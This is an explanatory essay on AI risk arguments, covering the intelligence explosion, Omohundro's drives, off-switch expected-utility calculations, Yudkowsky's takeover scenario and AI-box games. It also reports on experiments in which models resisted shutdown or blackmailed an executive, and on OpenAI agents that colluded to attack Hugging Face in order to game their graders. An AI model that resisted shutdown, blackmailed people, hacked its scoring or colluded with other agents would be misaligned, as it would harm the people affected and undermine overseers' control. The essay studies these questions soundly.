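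Growing difficulty slows an explosion without necessarily preventing it. Suppose that a machine's useful research effort is proportional to *I*<sup>*a*</sup>, and that the effort needed for each further 1% of improvement is proportional to *I*<sup>*b*</sup>. Then *r* in the earlier equation equals 1 + *a* − *b*, and growth accelerates towards an explosion whenever effort grows faster than difficulty. The history of chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than Thorstad's use of it implies. An 18-fold increase in difficulty over about 21 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If every doubling had also given the industry, say, 30% more research effort at no cost, progress would have sped up.

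Thorstad also doubts that better machines would supply that extra effort. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. If intelligence rose in step with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which few people would believe. This objection is serious, but it depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, for example, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument works on some measures of intelligence and fails on others.

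The two remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physics. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times faster. New factories, power stations and chips take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. These objections make growth within days or weeks hard to believe, but they are much weaker against growth over several years. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into one year, and physical limits may be far above what a human brain can do.

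A newer objection, from Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), is that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people have reason to fear the AI itself. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a defeater, because the machine could build its successor but would not want to. The argument is strongest for a machine that acts for itself. An AI system doing research on a company's instructions may build a successor whatever its interests are, and if it started to refuse, its owners would have a different control problem. Salib concludes that regulators should pay more attention to the other risks of AI rather than relax.

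### AI systems that do AI research in 2026

In 2008 there was almost no evidence to test these arguments against, because no machine could do any useful part of an AI researcher's job. Machines can now do some useful parts of that job, so there is more evidence, but most of the figures come from companies describing their own work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

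OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

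None of these figures measures the speed of progress, which the equation describes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, reports no sustained doubling of the pace. This is also the company's own finding, but a laboratory that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to choose it. It fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If Claude did 26% of a fixed sequence of work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole sequence would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace.

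Outside evidence is scarcer and more sobering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Still, the result suggests that building and running experiments has become much easier to automate than deciding what they show.

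The trend gives more support to those who expect an explosion. According to Anthropic's June report, the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, by 2027 systems could handle work that takes people weeks. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially, and this is a good candidate. But laboratories have also been spending much more on computers and staff, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from AI systems themselves, which is the only part that is evidence of a feedback loop.

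In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on where this might lead. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The researchers' standing makes this worth attention, but Pachocki and Clark work for companies that sell the technology, and an extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, which Thorstad disputes.

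The feedback loop that Good described therefore exists only in part. AI systems write much of the code for their successors, but people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Nothing published so far shows returns above 1. Low and high returns would look much alike at this stage, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence against a later one. Early evidence favours Hanson in his disagreement with Yudkowsky, since two rival companies announced comparable progress within two weeks of each other in September 2026. But Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap only after a threshold that nobody yet knows how to measure.

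## A machine with a harmless goal that resists being switched off

A machine could become hard to control before it surpassed its designers. On 3 March 2008, at the workshop that followed the AGI-08 conference, Omohundro spent ten minutes arguing that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off. Arkin had ended his talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines, and Omohundro answered that chess machines could be dangerous too.

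### The chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Engineers can build it from neural networks, logical rules or something else, as long as it can foresee how its actions will affect its own future. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible.

Such a robot would have reason to improve its own software, because finding a better way to search for moves takes effort once but helps in every later game. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid this, since a clever machine would treat a ban as one more obstacle to better chess. The robot would be much more reluctant to change its goal. If someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, and it would judge the change only by its present goal. It would therefore resist,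 even if its owners were trying to correct their own mistake.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Roboticists often tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug a machine, but an unplugged robot wins no games, so this one has reason to prevent it. If a roboticist keeps trying, the robot has reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against killing him. Money and computing power would also help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them.

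In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The robot can have them without feeling hunger or fear. Because drives can be counteracted, his argument is a warning about design, not a prediction that every machine will rebel. He thought that without precautions the robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, even though its engineers had chosen its only goal. He wanted engineers to give machines cooperative goals and governments to back these up with laws.

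### Expected utility and circular preferences

A goal like winning at chess leaves many choices open. A robot that also plays checkers needs to know how much checkers is worth one game of chess, and any robot has to compare safe plans with risky ones. Economists handle both problems with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The expected utility of an action *a* is the number for each possible outcome *o*, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added up:

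EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Omohundro expected capable machines to end up choosing whichever action has the highest expected utility, even if nobody had designed them to. He relied on a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It implies that an agent that chooses differently can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep travelling in circles, and if it pays a dollar for each move, it will lose three dollars on every lap and end up where it started. Competition removes such weaknesses from companies and animals, but only those that a rival is already exploiting. A machine that could inspect its own design could look for the rest in advance.

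This is the weakest step in the argument. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that people are not expected-utility maximisers either, yet they seldom lose money to the same trick repeatedly. A machine that could keep its losses small would have little reason to become perfectly consistent. It might also have a reason not to, because a maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out. If the machine became one before it had written down all its values, it could lose some of them for good.

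They also test the drives in general against human behavior, pointing out that many people turn down powerful careers and some avoid becoming more rational. They quote the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that the more learned and witty people were, the fitter they were to act for Satan. A reader replied under the post that someone who gives up a clear head for pleasure is trading something useful for something they want for its own sake, which the argument for the drives allows. This is a fair reply about pleasure, but it does less to explain Cotton's warning.

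A deeper difficulty is that any series of choices maximises some utility function, however odd. A robot that always lets people switch it off maximises one that gives obedience a very high value. The theorem therefore implies nothing about off switches unless we also assume that the robot's goal is simple and concerns chess rather than obedience. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that machines almost certainly could develop the drives, but that showing they probably would requires further assumptions. The off-switch argument does not depend on the theorem, though, because the robot only has to compare two futures and favour the one with more chess in it.

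Omohundro listed three exceptions to the rule that machines protect their goals. The first is a goal that refers to itself. For example, a machine whose goal is to have its stored goal set to zero for as long as possible will overwrite that goal. The second is a goal that takes up so much memory that the machine gains more than it loses by deleting the parts it is unlikely to need. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is a machine that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. He later added that a machine will accept a new goal if the alternative is worse. A defeated military system, for example, might agree to changes that keep some of its original goals rather than be destroyed.

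Omohundro also discussed "wireheading", a term that comes from rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. A chess robot built to raise the number in its win counter could raise the number without playing. Omohundro thought engineers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of real games. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, describes an actual case from Lenat's program Eurisko, which wrote its own rules and scored them by their discoveries. One rule earned almost the highest possible score by adding its name to the discoverers of every valuable idea. Lenat finally had to put part of the code where the program could not change it. Another rule called for deleting all machine-made rules because they were terrible, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. Eurisko could not foresee the consequences of its changes,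 so it is a good example of wireheading but provides little evidence about self-protection.

### When disabling the switch pays

An invented example shows how much depends on the robot's goal. A robot plays 1,000 games a year for ten years and values only the number of games. At the start of each year there is a 10% chance that its owners switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects

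1,000 × (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 5,860 games.

If the machine can disable the switch before the first year begins by giving up 50 games, its expected total is 9,950 games. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Invented case | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Every game counts | 5,860 | 9,950 |
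| Only the first 100 games count | 90 | 100 |
| Disobedience costs as much as 1,000 games | 5,860 | 8,950 |
| Disobedience costs as much as 5,000 games | 5,860 | 4,950 |
| The same penalty of 5,000, but the robot can play for 100 years | 9,000 | 94,950 |
| A switched-off robot gets credit for the games it would have played | 10,000 | 9,950 |

Capping the goal reduces the gain from about 4,090 games to 10, but does not remove it. Stuart Russell made a similar point in Scientific American with a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. It has reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. But it has so little to gain that even a slight preference for obedience would stop it from disabling the switch, and it has no reason to resist after it has delivered the coffee.

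Making a robot value obedience works only if the value is large enough. A penalty of 5,000 games makes the ten-year robot obey but fails completely when the robot can play for a century. Engineers who set a fixed penalty would therefore have to know in advance the most a machine could gain by disobeying.

The design in the last row avoids that problem by making the robot indifferent to being switched off. The credit has to be exactly right, because a robot that earned slightly more by being off would try to get people to switch it off. An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep its switch in working order.

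All these cases assume that the robot is certain to succeed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when a machine might defeat people but cannot be confident of it, because a lower chance of success also weakens the motive to try. Suppose the owners switch the robot off at once if they catch it tampering. The robot expects 5,860 games if it cooperates and 9,950 if it tampers successfully, so tampering is worthwhile only if it has more than a 59% chance of working. If the owners also reduce the yearly chance of a shutdown from 10% to 2%, the robot expects about 8,960 games by cooperating, and tampering must have at least a 90% chance of working to be worthwhile.

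Shulman therefore suggested building machines whose demands people could easily satisfy, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. This helps with moderately powerful machines but offers no protection against one that is sure to win. The promises also require owners to give up some control to keep the rest, since they must commit to using the switch less often.

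### What a formal model could prove

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of Omohundro's argument mathematically. The title uses Bostrom's later name for Omohundro's drives. They are instrumental because they serve another goal, and convergent because very different goals lead to them. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

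Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Its resources determine which actions are available, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent adds up the value of the final state of every region and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

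Under the main theorem, if an agent can extract resources without a lasting loss from a region it is indifferent to, and those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan exploits that region. A further theorem extends this to a region the agent cares about, provided that the agent gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, in which the agent tries to produce as many ones as it can. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. The universe might have two regions of four bits each. The agent's own region contains four zeros, and people live in the other, which the agent doesn't care about. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and scores 2. If it burns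 all four of theirs, it can flip all four of its own, and scores 4. Even if the agent cared about the people's region, it would rearrange the bits there to suit its own values rather than theirs.

In the model, an agent that can get plenty of resources elsewhere still gains by taking the Earth's too, unless taking them would use up more than it gains. Those resources include sunlight, which delivers roughly ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued instead that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has so many resources. The agent likewise prefers trade only while it brings in more than force would.

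Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is more or less omniscient, since it always finds the best plan. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely. The proof therefore supports the drive to gather resources much better than it supports resistance to an off switch. They conclude that people should either not build powerful goal-maximising agents or make sure the goal includes what people care about.

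### Would intelligence make a machine ethical?

Mark Waser replied to Omohundro within the year in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008). He argued that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a state that intelligent systems tend to move towards from many starting points. He cited humans as evidence, since anyone with enough foresight realises that ignoring everybody else works only until the others turn against them.

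The threat of human retaliation may not deter a machine. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness. A machine might find that kindness helps it achieve its goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman thought none of these was reliable without deliberate design. Kindness is useful to a machine only while people can reward or punish it, and a machine that protects its goals would resist acquiring new ones.

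By 2014 Waser had conceded that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He still believed that sociability must eventually win, even if nobody can threaten the machine, because a group of diverse minds does better than a single huge one. To deal with badly designed machines, he proposed giving machines moral emotions, like human guilt and shame, that they could not edit. Omohundro could have accepted most of this, because the proposal explicitly counteracts the drives.

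Goertzel objected to the confidence of the people who relied on Omohundro. In an October 2010 post published by IEET, he responded to what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for this, so he assembled one himself. Its premises were that a mind picked at random would probably be unfriendly, that human values are so fragile that a rough copy would soon go wrong, that machines would improve themselves too fast for people to intervene, and that this rapid take-off would end badly unless somebody had proved the design safe.

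He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values have constantly changed and survived, and he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence gradually enough for people to notice. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, but said that showing a scary outcome is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He was more worried about nasty people using early AI systems for destruction.

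Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe. Nobody knows how to define "safe" or "friendly" precisely enough for a proof, and he thought general intelligence on real computers would always be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their behavior before deciding whether to go further. This is a strong reply to people who demanded a proof before any experiments, but a weaker one to Omohundro, who had asked for careful design rather than proof and whose argument doesn't depend on fragile values or a rapid take-off.

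### Whether programs have goals, and which ones

Jan Broersen, who led a research project on responsible AI at Utrecht University, rejected the premise that a chess program has goals. His project's post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that the goals belong to the programmers, and that the program only searches a space of possibilities they defined. Even if it is convenient to speak of a program's "goal", the post says, a chess program's goal has meaning only within chess. However much computing power the program had, its search would never include stealing more computers, because stealing is not a chess move.

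This is right about Deep Blue, and it usefully corrects the idea that a strong enough chess engine would suddenly turn on its opponent. But Omohundro was describing a robot that can act in the world and reason about its own future. Broersen allowed for that case. If somebody taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill people, he wrote, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. The disagreement is therefore largely about which machines people will build. A language model with access to email and a computer can consider almost anything that people can describe in words, so Broersen's main objection hardly applies to it.

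Recent philosophers have asked which goals lead to the drives. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow considered rational agents whose desires are drawn at random. He found that they tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources, which were also on Bostrom's list. An agent whose desires are unknown might prefer a world without itself. Gallow concluded that the drives at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

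The result is a good answer to arguments based on random minds, such as Goertzel's reconstruction of the "Scary Idea". It is less reassuring about the machines that companies sell, because people give those machines tasks rather than random goals, and a machine usually has to keep running to finish a task.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), found some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but thought it might predict little, because often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This fits Shulman's analysis, since in both accounts the drives matter most for machines far stronger than those of 2008.

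### Tests on language models

Goertzel's proposal to build early systems and watch how they behave became practical once language models could act as agents. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues published Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known experiment, a model handled email for a fictional firm, with instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails it read showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

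Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped, so the affair alone was not enough to cause it. Some models also attempted blackmail when the replacement had the same goal. This does not fit Omohundro's argument very well, because a successor with the same goal could achieve it. But he thought a machine would trust its own commitment to a goal more than another machine's.

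The percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options and put the compromising information in front of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use at the time, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

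Palisade Research, a California nonprofit, ran an experiment closer to Omohundro's off switch. Partway through a set of simple maths problems, a model received a warning that the computer it was using would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it, while the Claude and Gemini models in the test complied every time.

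Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish then extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite instructions not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying for developers, who put standing rules in the system prompt and expect them to take priority.

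Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). The models were instructed to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but weren't told which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When the researchers stated that complying with a shutdown took priority, Gemini and the OpenAI models they tried stopped resisting.

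Palisade then clarified its instructions. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Grok 4 and o3 still sometimes interfered with being shut down, and that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

The two explanations are also more similar than they sound. Omohundro's robot disables the switch only because it has games left to play, not because it values its own existence. A model that puts an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown, until someone tells it which takes priority, fits his definition of a drive quite well. Encouragingly, a single clear sentence was enough to counteract this tendency in the models DeepMind tested.

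In early 2026 Palisade ran a similar test with a robot dog controlled by Grok 4. The robot had to patrol a room and could see a person press a button marked as its shutdown control. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated runs. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour is not limited to maths problems on a screen.

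In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research, without claiming that the risk was imaginary. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers who were fond of their animals read too much into a few striking exchanges. They argued that studies of scheming AI rely too heavily on anecdotes, often lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition, and describe behaviour with words such as "wants" that assume what the study should test.

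Their criticism is strongest against reports based on a few alarming transcripts. It is weaker against Palisade's larger study, which varied the instructions over many thousands of runs, and the blackmail experiment, which had a control. But it still applies to both if anyone calls the result "self-preservation", because a model could behave this way to finish a task, to follow what it takes to be its instructions, or to imitate stories about machines that resist being switched off.

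Anthropic came to favour the last of these explanations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), it attributed the blackmail mainly to Internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. It also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail in all runs of the test, after training that included explanations of why such conduct is wrong. If the training worked, developers can counteract the tendency, as Omohundro's definition allows. But newer Claude models often recognise tests, and Claude Opus 4 had behaved far better when it said it was in one, which weakens the perfect score as evidence.

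## A single system that takes power over the world

A machine with good reason to resist its owners may still lack the means, since a program has no hands, bank account or legal rights. Yudkowsky gave the best-known account of how a program might take over the world anyway. Bostrom had already named the result a "singleton".

### From a network connection to a technology of its own

Yudkowsky described the route in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It begins with a system that thinks far faster than people and can send messages over the Internet. The system solves a scientific problem that human researchers have not, and orders what it needs from ordinary businesses. It then gets at least one person to do the physical work by payment, blackmail or deception. This produces a crude first tool, which the system uses to make better ones until it no longer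 needs human help. Yudkowsky's example of the final technology was molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom and existed only in theory. A system that controlled it would not need robot armies. People would die because, as he put it, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

He imagined that the whole sequence might take about a week, which would be a long time for the machine. Signals in nerves travel at about a half-millionth of the speed of light, and he calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would be physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,500 years' thinking in a week.

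Yudkowsky presented the route as an example, not a forecast. He warned readers about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable as it gains details, even though each added detail makes it less probable. His general claim was that a very capable system would look for a quick way to affect the world on a large scale, and would try another if one was blocked. An objection to nanotechnology therefore doesn't refute the general claim, even if it rules out the example. This is a fair defence, but it makes the claim hard to test, because ruling out any particular path doesn't count against it.

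### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control such things as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule would all be singletons. The agency could also consist of many independent people or machines, as long as they settled the most important questions together.

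Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. A bad one would be worse than any government in history, because it would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees if it failed. With good enough surveillance, it might last for ever.

He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This prediction covers singletons of every kind and sets no time limit, so we can infer very little from it about a hostile machine. His main evidence was the long growth of political units from bands of hunters to nation states and international organisations. Recent history fits that trend less well, since the United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now.

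Bostrom also described how one agency might take power over the world by gaining a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, then using it to stop everyone else from catching up. He added that trying to create a singleton by force could be damaging and risky while opponents still had significant power. Much of the dispute about takeover therefore concerns how large a lead one system could gain before anyone reacted.

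### The AI-box games

An obvious precaution is to keep the machine off the network. Its operators could talk to it through a text terminal and connect it to the outside world only once they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because a machine far more intelligent than its operators could persuade them to let it out. When people told him that no argument could make them do that, he offered to play the machine himself.

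Yudkowsky published these rules for the game:

- The players type messages to each other in private for at least two hours. The person guarding the machine, called the gatekeeper, has to keep talking but may refuse to release it for any reason, or for none.
- The machine wins only if the gatekeeper willingly lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count.
- The person playing the machine can promise anything within the story but cannot offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats.
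- Neither player ever reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

He wrote most of these rules after the first two games, when the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. In March 2002 he played Nathan Russell, who would receive $10 for keeping the machine in, and in July he played David McFadzean for $20. Both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games for much higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. Another player, known as Tuxedage, won a game and then lost two against opponents who had paid to play.

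If the players reported the results honestly, the wins show that people who have firmly decided to refuse can still give in. A machine much more persuasive than Yudkowsky could presumably do at least as well against the same people.

Yudkowsky called the results of the games "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they cannot show how often a trained guard would give in. There were only a few games, and he preferred opponents who took the idea of superintelligence seriously. A contributor to the online discussion *AI in a box* suggested that this selected people who already sympathised with his views. Yudkowsky might have won by arguing that a release would make the danger of AI more widely known, which could persuade a sympathiser in a game but would be useless to a real machine. He kept the conversations secret so that readers could not tell themselves that his argument would have failed on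 them. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents anyone from checking his argument.

His two defeats suggest that gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose, as a real guard would. But a real machine could offer real rewards, might have months to make its case, and would not need the guard to release it willingly. Requiring several guards to agree would be a sensible improvement, though the games never tested it.

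The idea of confining an AI to a box is now dated. Companies sell AI agents for their ability to browse the web, send email and operate other software, so many systems start with the access that Yudkowsky's imaginary machine had to gain.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that experiments and factories take time, however fast the machine thinks. Yudkowsky replied that no law of nature makes physical work slow. He cited Eric Drexler, an engineer who had analysed molecular machines that would perform more than a million operations a second. He also asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to act on the outside world only through extremely slow mechanical arms. He argued that its people would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms.

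Fast-thinking machines would probably build faster arms, but they would have to build the first one with slow arms. At a million times human speed, a machine would wait the equivalent of 2,700 years for the result of a one-day experiment. It could use that time to plan the next experiment well, but a hundred experiments, each depending on the last, would still take more than three months. As with self-improvement, such delays are a stronger argument against a takeover within days than against one within years. People would have longer to notice a slow takeover, but Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop.

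Others objected that intelligence is not power, since clever people rarely rule the world. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people who make this objection are thinking of the difference between a professor and a chief executive, when they should think of the difference between humans and mice. He pointed out that guns are products of intelligence, and that people who call intelligence no match for a gun speak "as if guns had grown on trees". Social skill and persuasion also come from the brain, so a more capable mind might have more of those too.

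The comparison with animals shows that intelligence can lead to enormous power, but not that it does so quickly or for an individual. Humans needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to guns, and they did it in large societies that passed on what they learned. A single person alone in a forest is not much more powerful than a wolf. Yudkowsky's machine would have the advantage of starting with everything humans have written down, but it would also start in a world full of armed people.

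A system that tried to seize power would probably face rival machines. Hanson expected progress to spread among many competitors, so the rivals would be almost as capable, and their owners would not want to be conquered. Yudkowsky answered that a small lead can be decisive. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet humans crossed some threshold a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. But AI companies copy each other's inventions, hire each other's engineers and buy the same equipment, none of which chimpanzees could do with humans. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if the leading system improves too quickly for its rivals to copy it. Rivals would also be little help to people if the machines found it easier to cooperate with each other.

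Hanson also thought that machines would usually do better by trading with people than by robbing them. Machines that do business with each other need laws and property rights as much as people do, and seizing human property would weaken the rules that protect their own. This argument is persuasive if there are many machines of similar strength, as Hanson expected, but much less so for a system with no equals, which would not need the law to protect it. People might also have too little to sell, just as horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed.

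### Why estimates differ so much

A takeover requires several things to happen, and small disagreements about each add up to a large disagreement about the whole. One way to divide the story is into six steps:

1. The system's goals conflict with what people want.
2. Its developers fail to notice this before they put it to use.
3. It gains the ability to act well beyond the computers its owners gave it.
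4. It gets people or other machines to do physical work for it.
5. It acquires a technology or resource that nobody else can match.
6. People and rival machines fail to stop it.

If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. Two people could therefore agree that every step has at least a 50% chance and still give estimates of the chance of a takeover that differ by a factor of 17.

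The six steps are probably not independent, though. A system's goals may have little to do with its ability, but the other five steps all become easier as its ability grows. A system that can deceive its developers can probably also persuade a stranger to work for it. There may also be several routes to power. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of machine ability. The table shows how much each change matters.

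| Average chance of each step | One route, independent steps | One route, steps 2 to 6 linked by ability | Three routes that share steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 55% | 78% |
| 80% | 26% | 36% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 19% | 4.4% |

In the linked column, there is an even chance that the system is far more capable than people. If it is, steps 2 to 6 each have a 95% chance. If it is not, they have whatever lower chance keeps the average the same. In the last column, the three routes are otherwise independent.

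The bottom row, the chance of a takeover, changes most. Linking the steps raises it from 1.6% to 19%, although the average chance of each step is still 50%. Nearly all of that 19% comes from the case in which the machine is far more capable than people, so the estimate largely depends on how likely that case is. Multiplying six cautious estimates may give a tiny result because it counts the same doubt repeatedly.

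The links can also work the other way. A machine that tries one route and fails may alert its owners, who then close the others. The numbers in the table are invented, so they can't justify a high or low estimate. They do show that a takeover can require many steps and still have a non-negligible chance of happening, though describing each step vividly doesn't make it likely.

### What AI agents had done by late 2026

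The strongest new evidence concerns the step where a system starts to act beyond the computers its owners gave it. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines more than a thousand records of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

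Their most important finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work, so that they could cheat. Many had received tasks they could not complete honestly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Nothing in the findings suggests that they sought power over people. That is only partly reassuring, because, like Omohundro's chess robot, they were willing to do harm for another goal, in this case a test score.

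The attack is also relevant to the hope that other machines would resist. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But all the agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so they had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Machines that worked for rival companies might behave differently.

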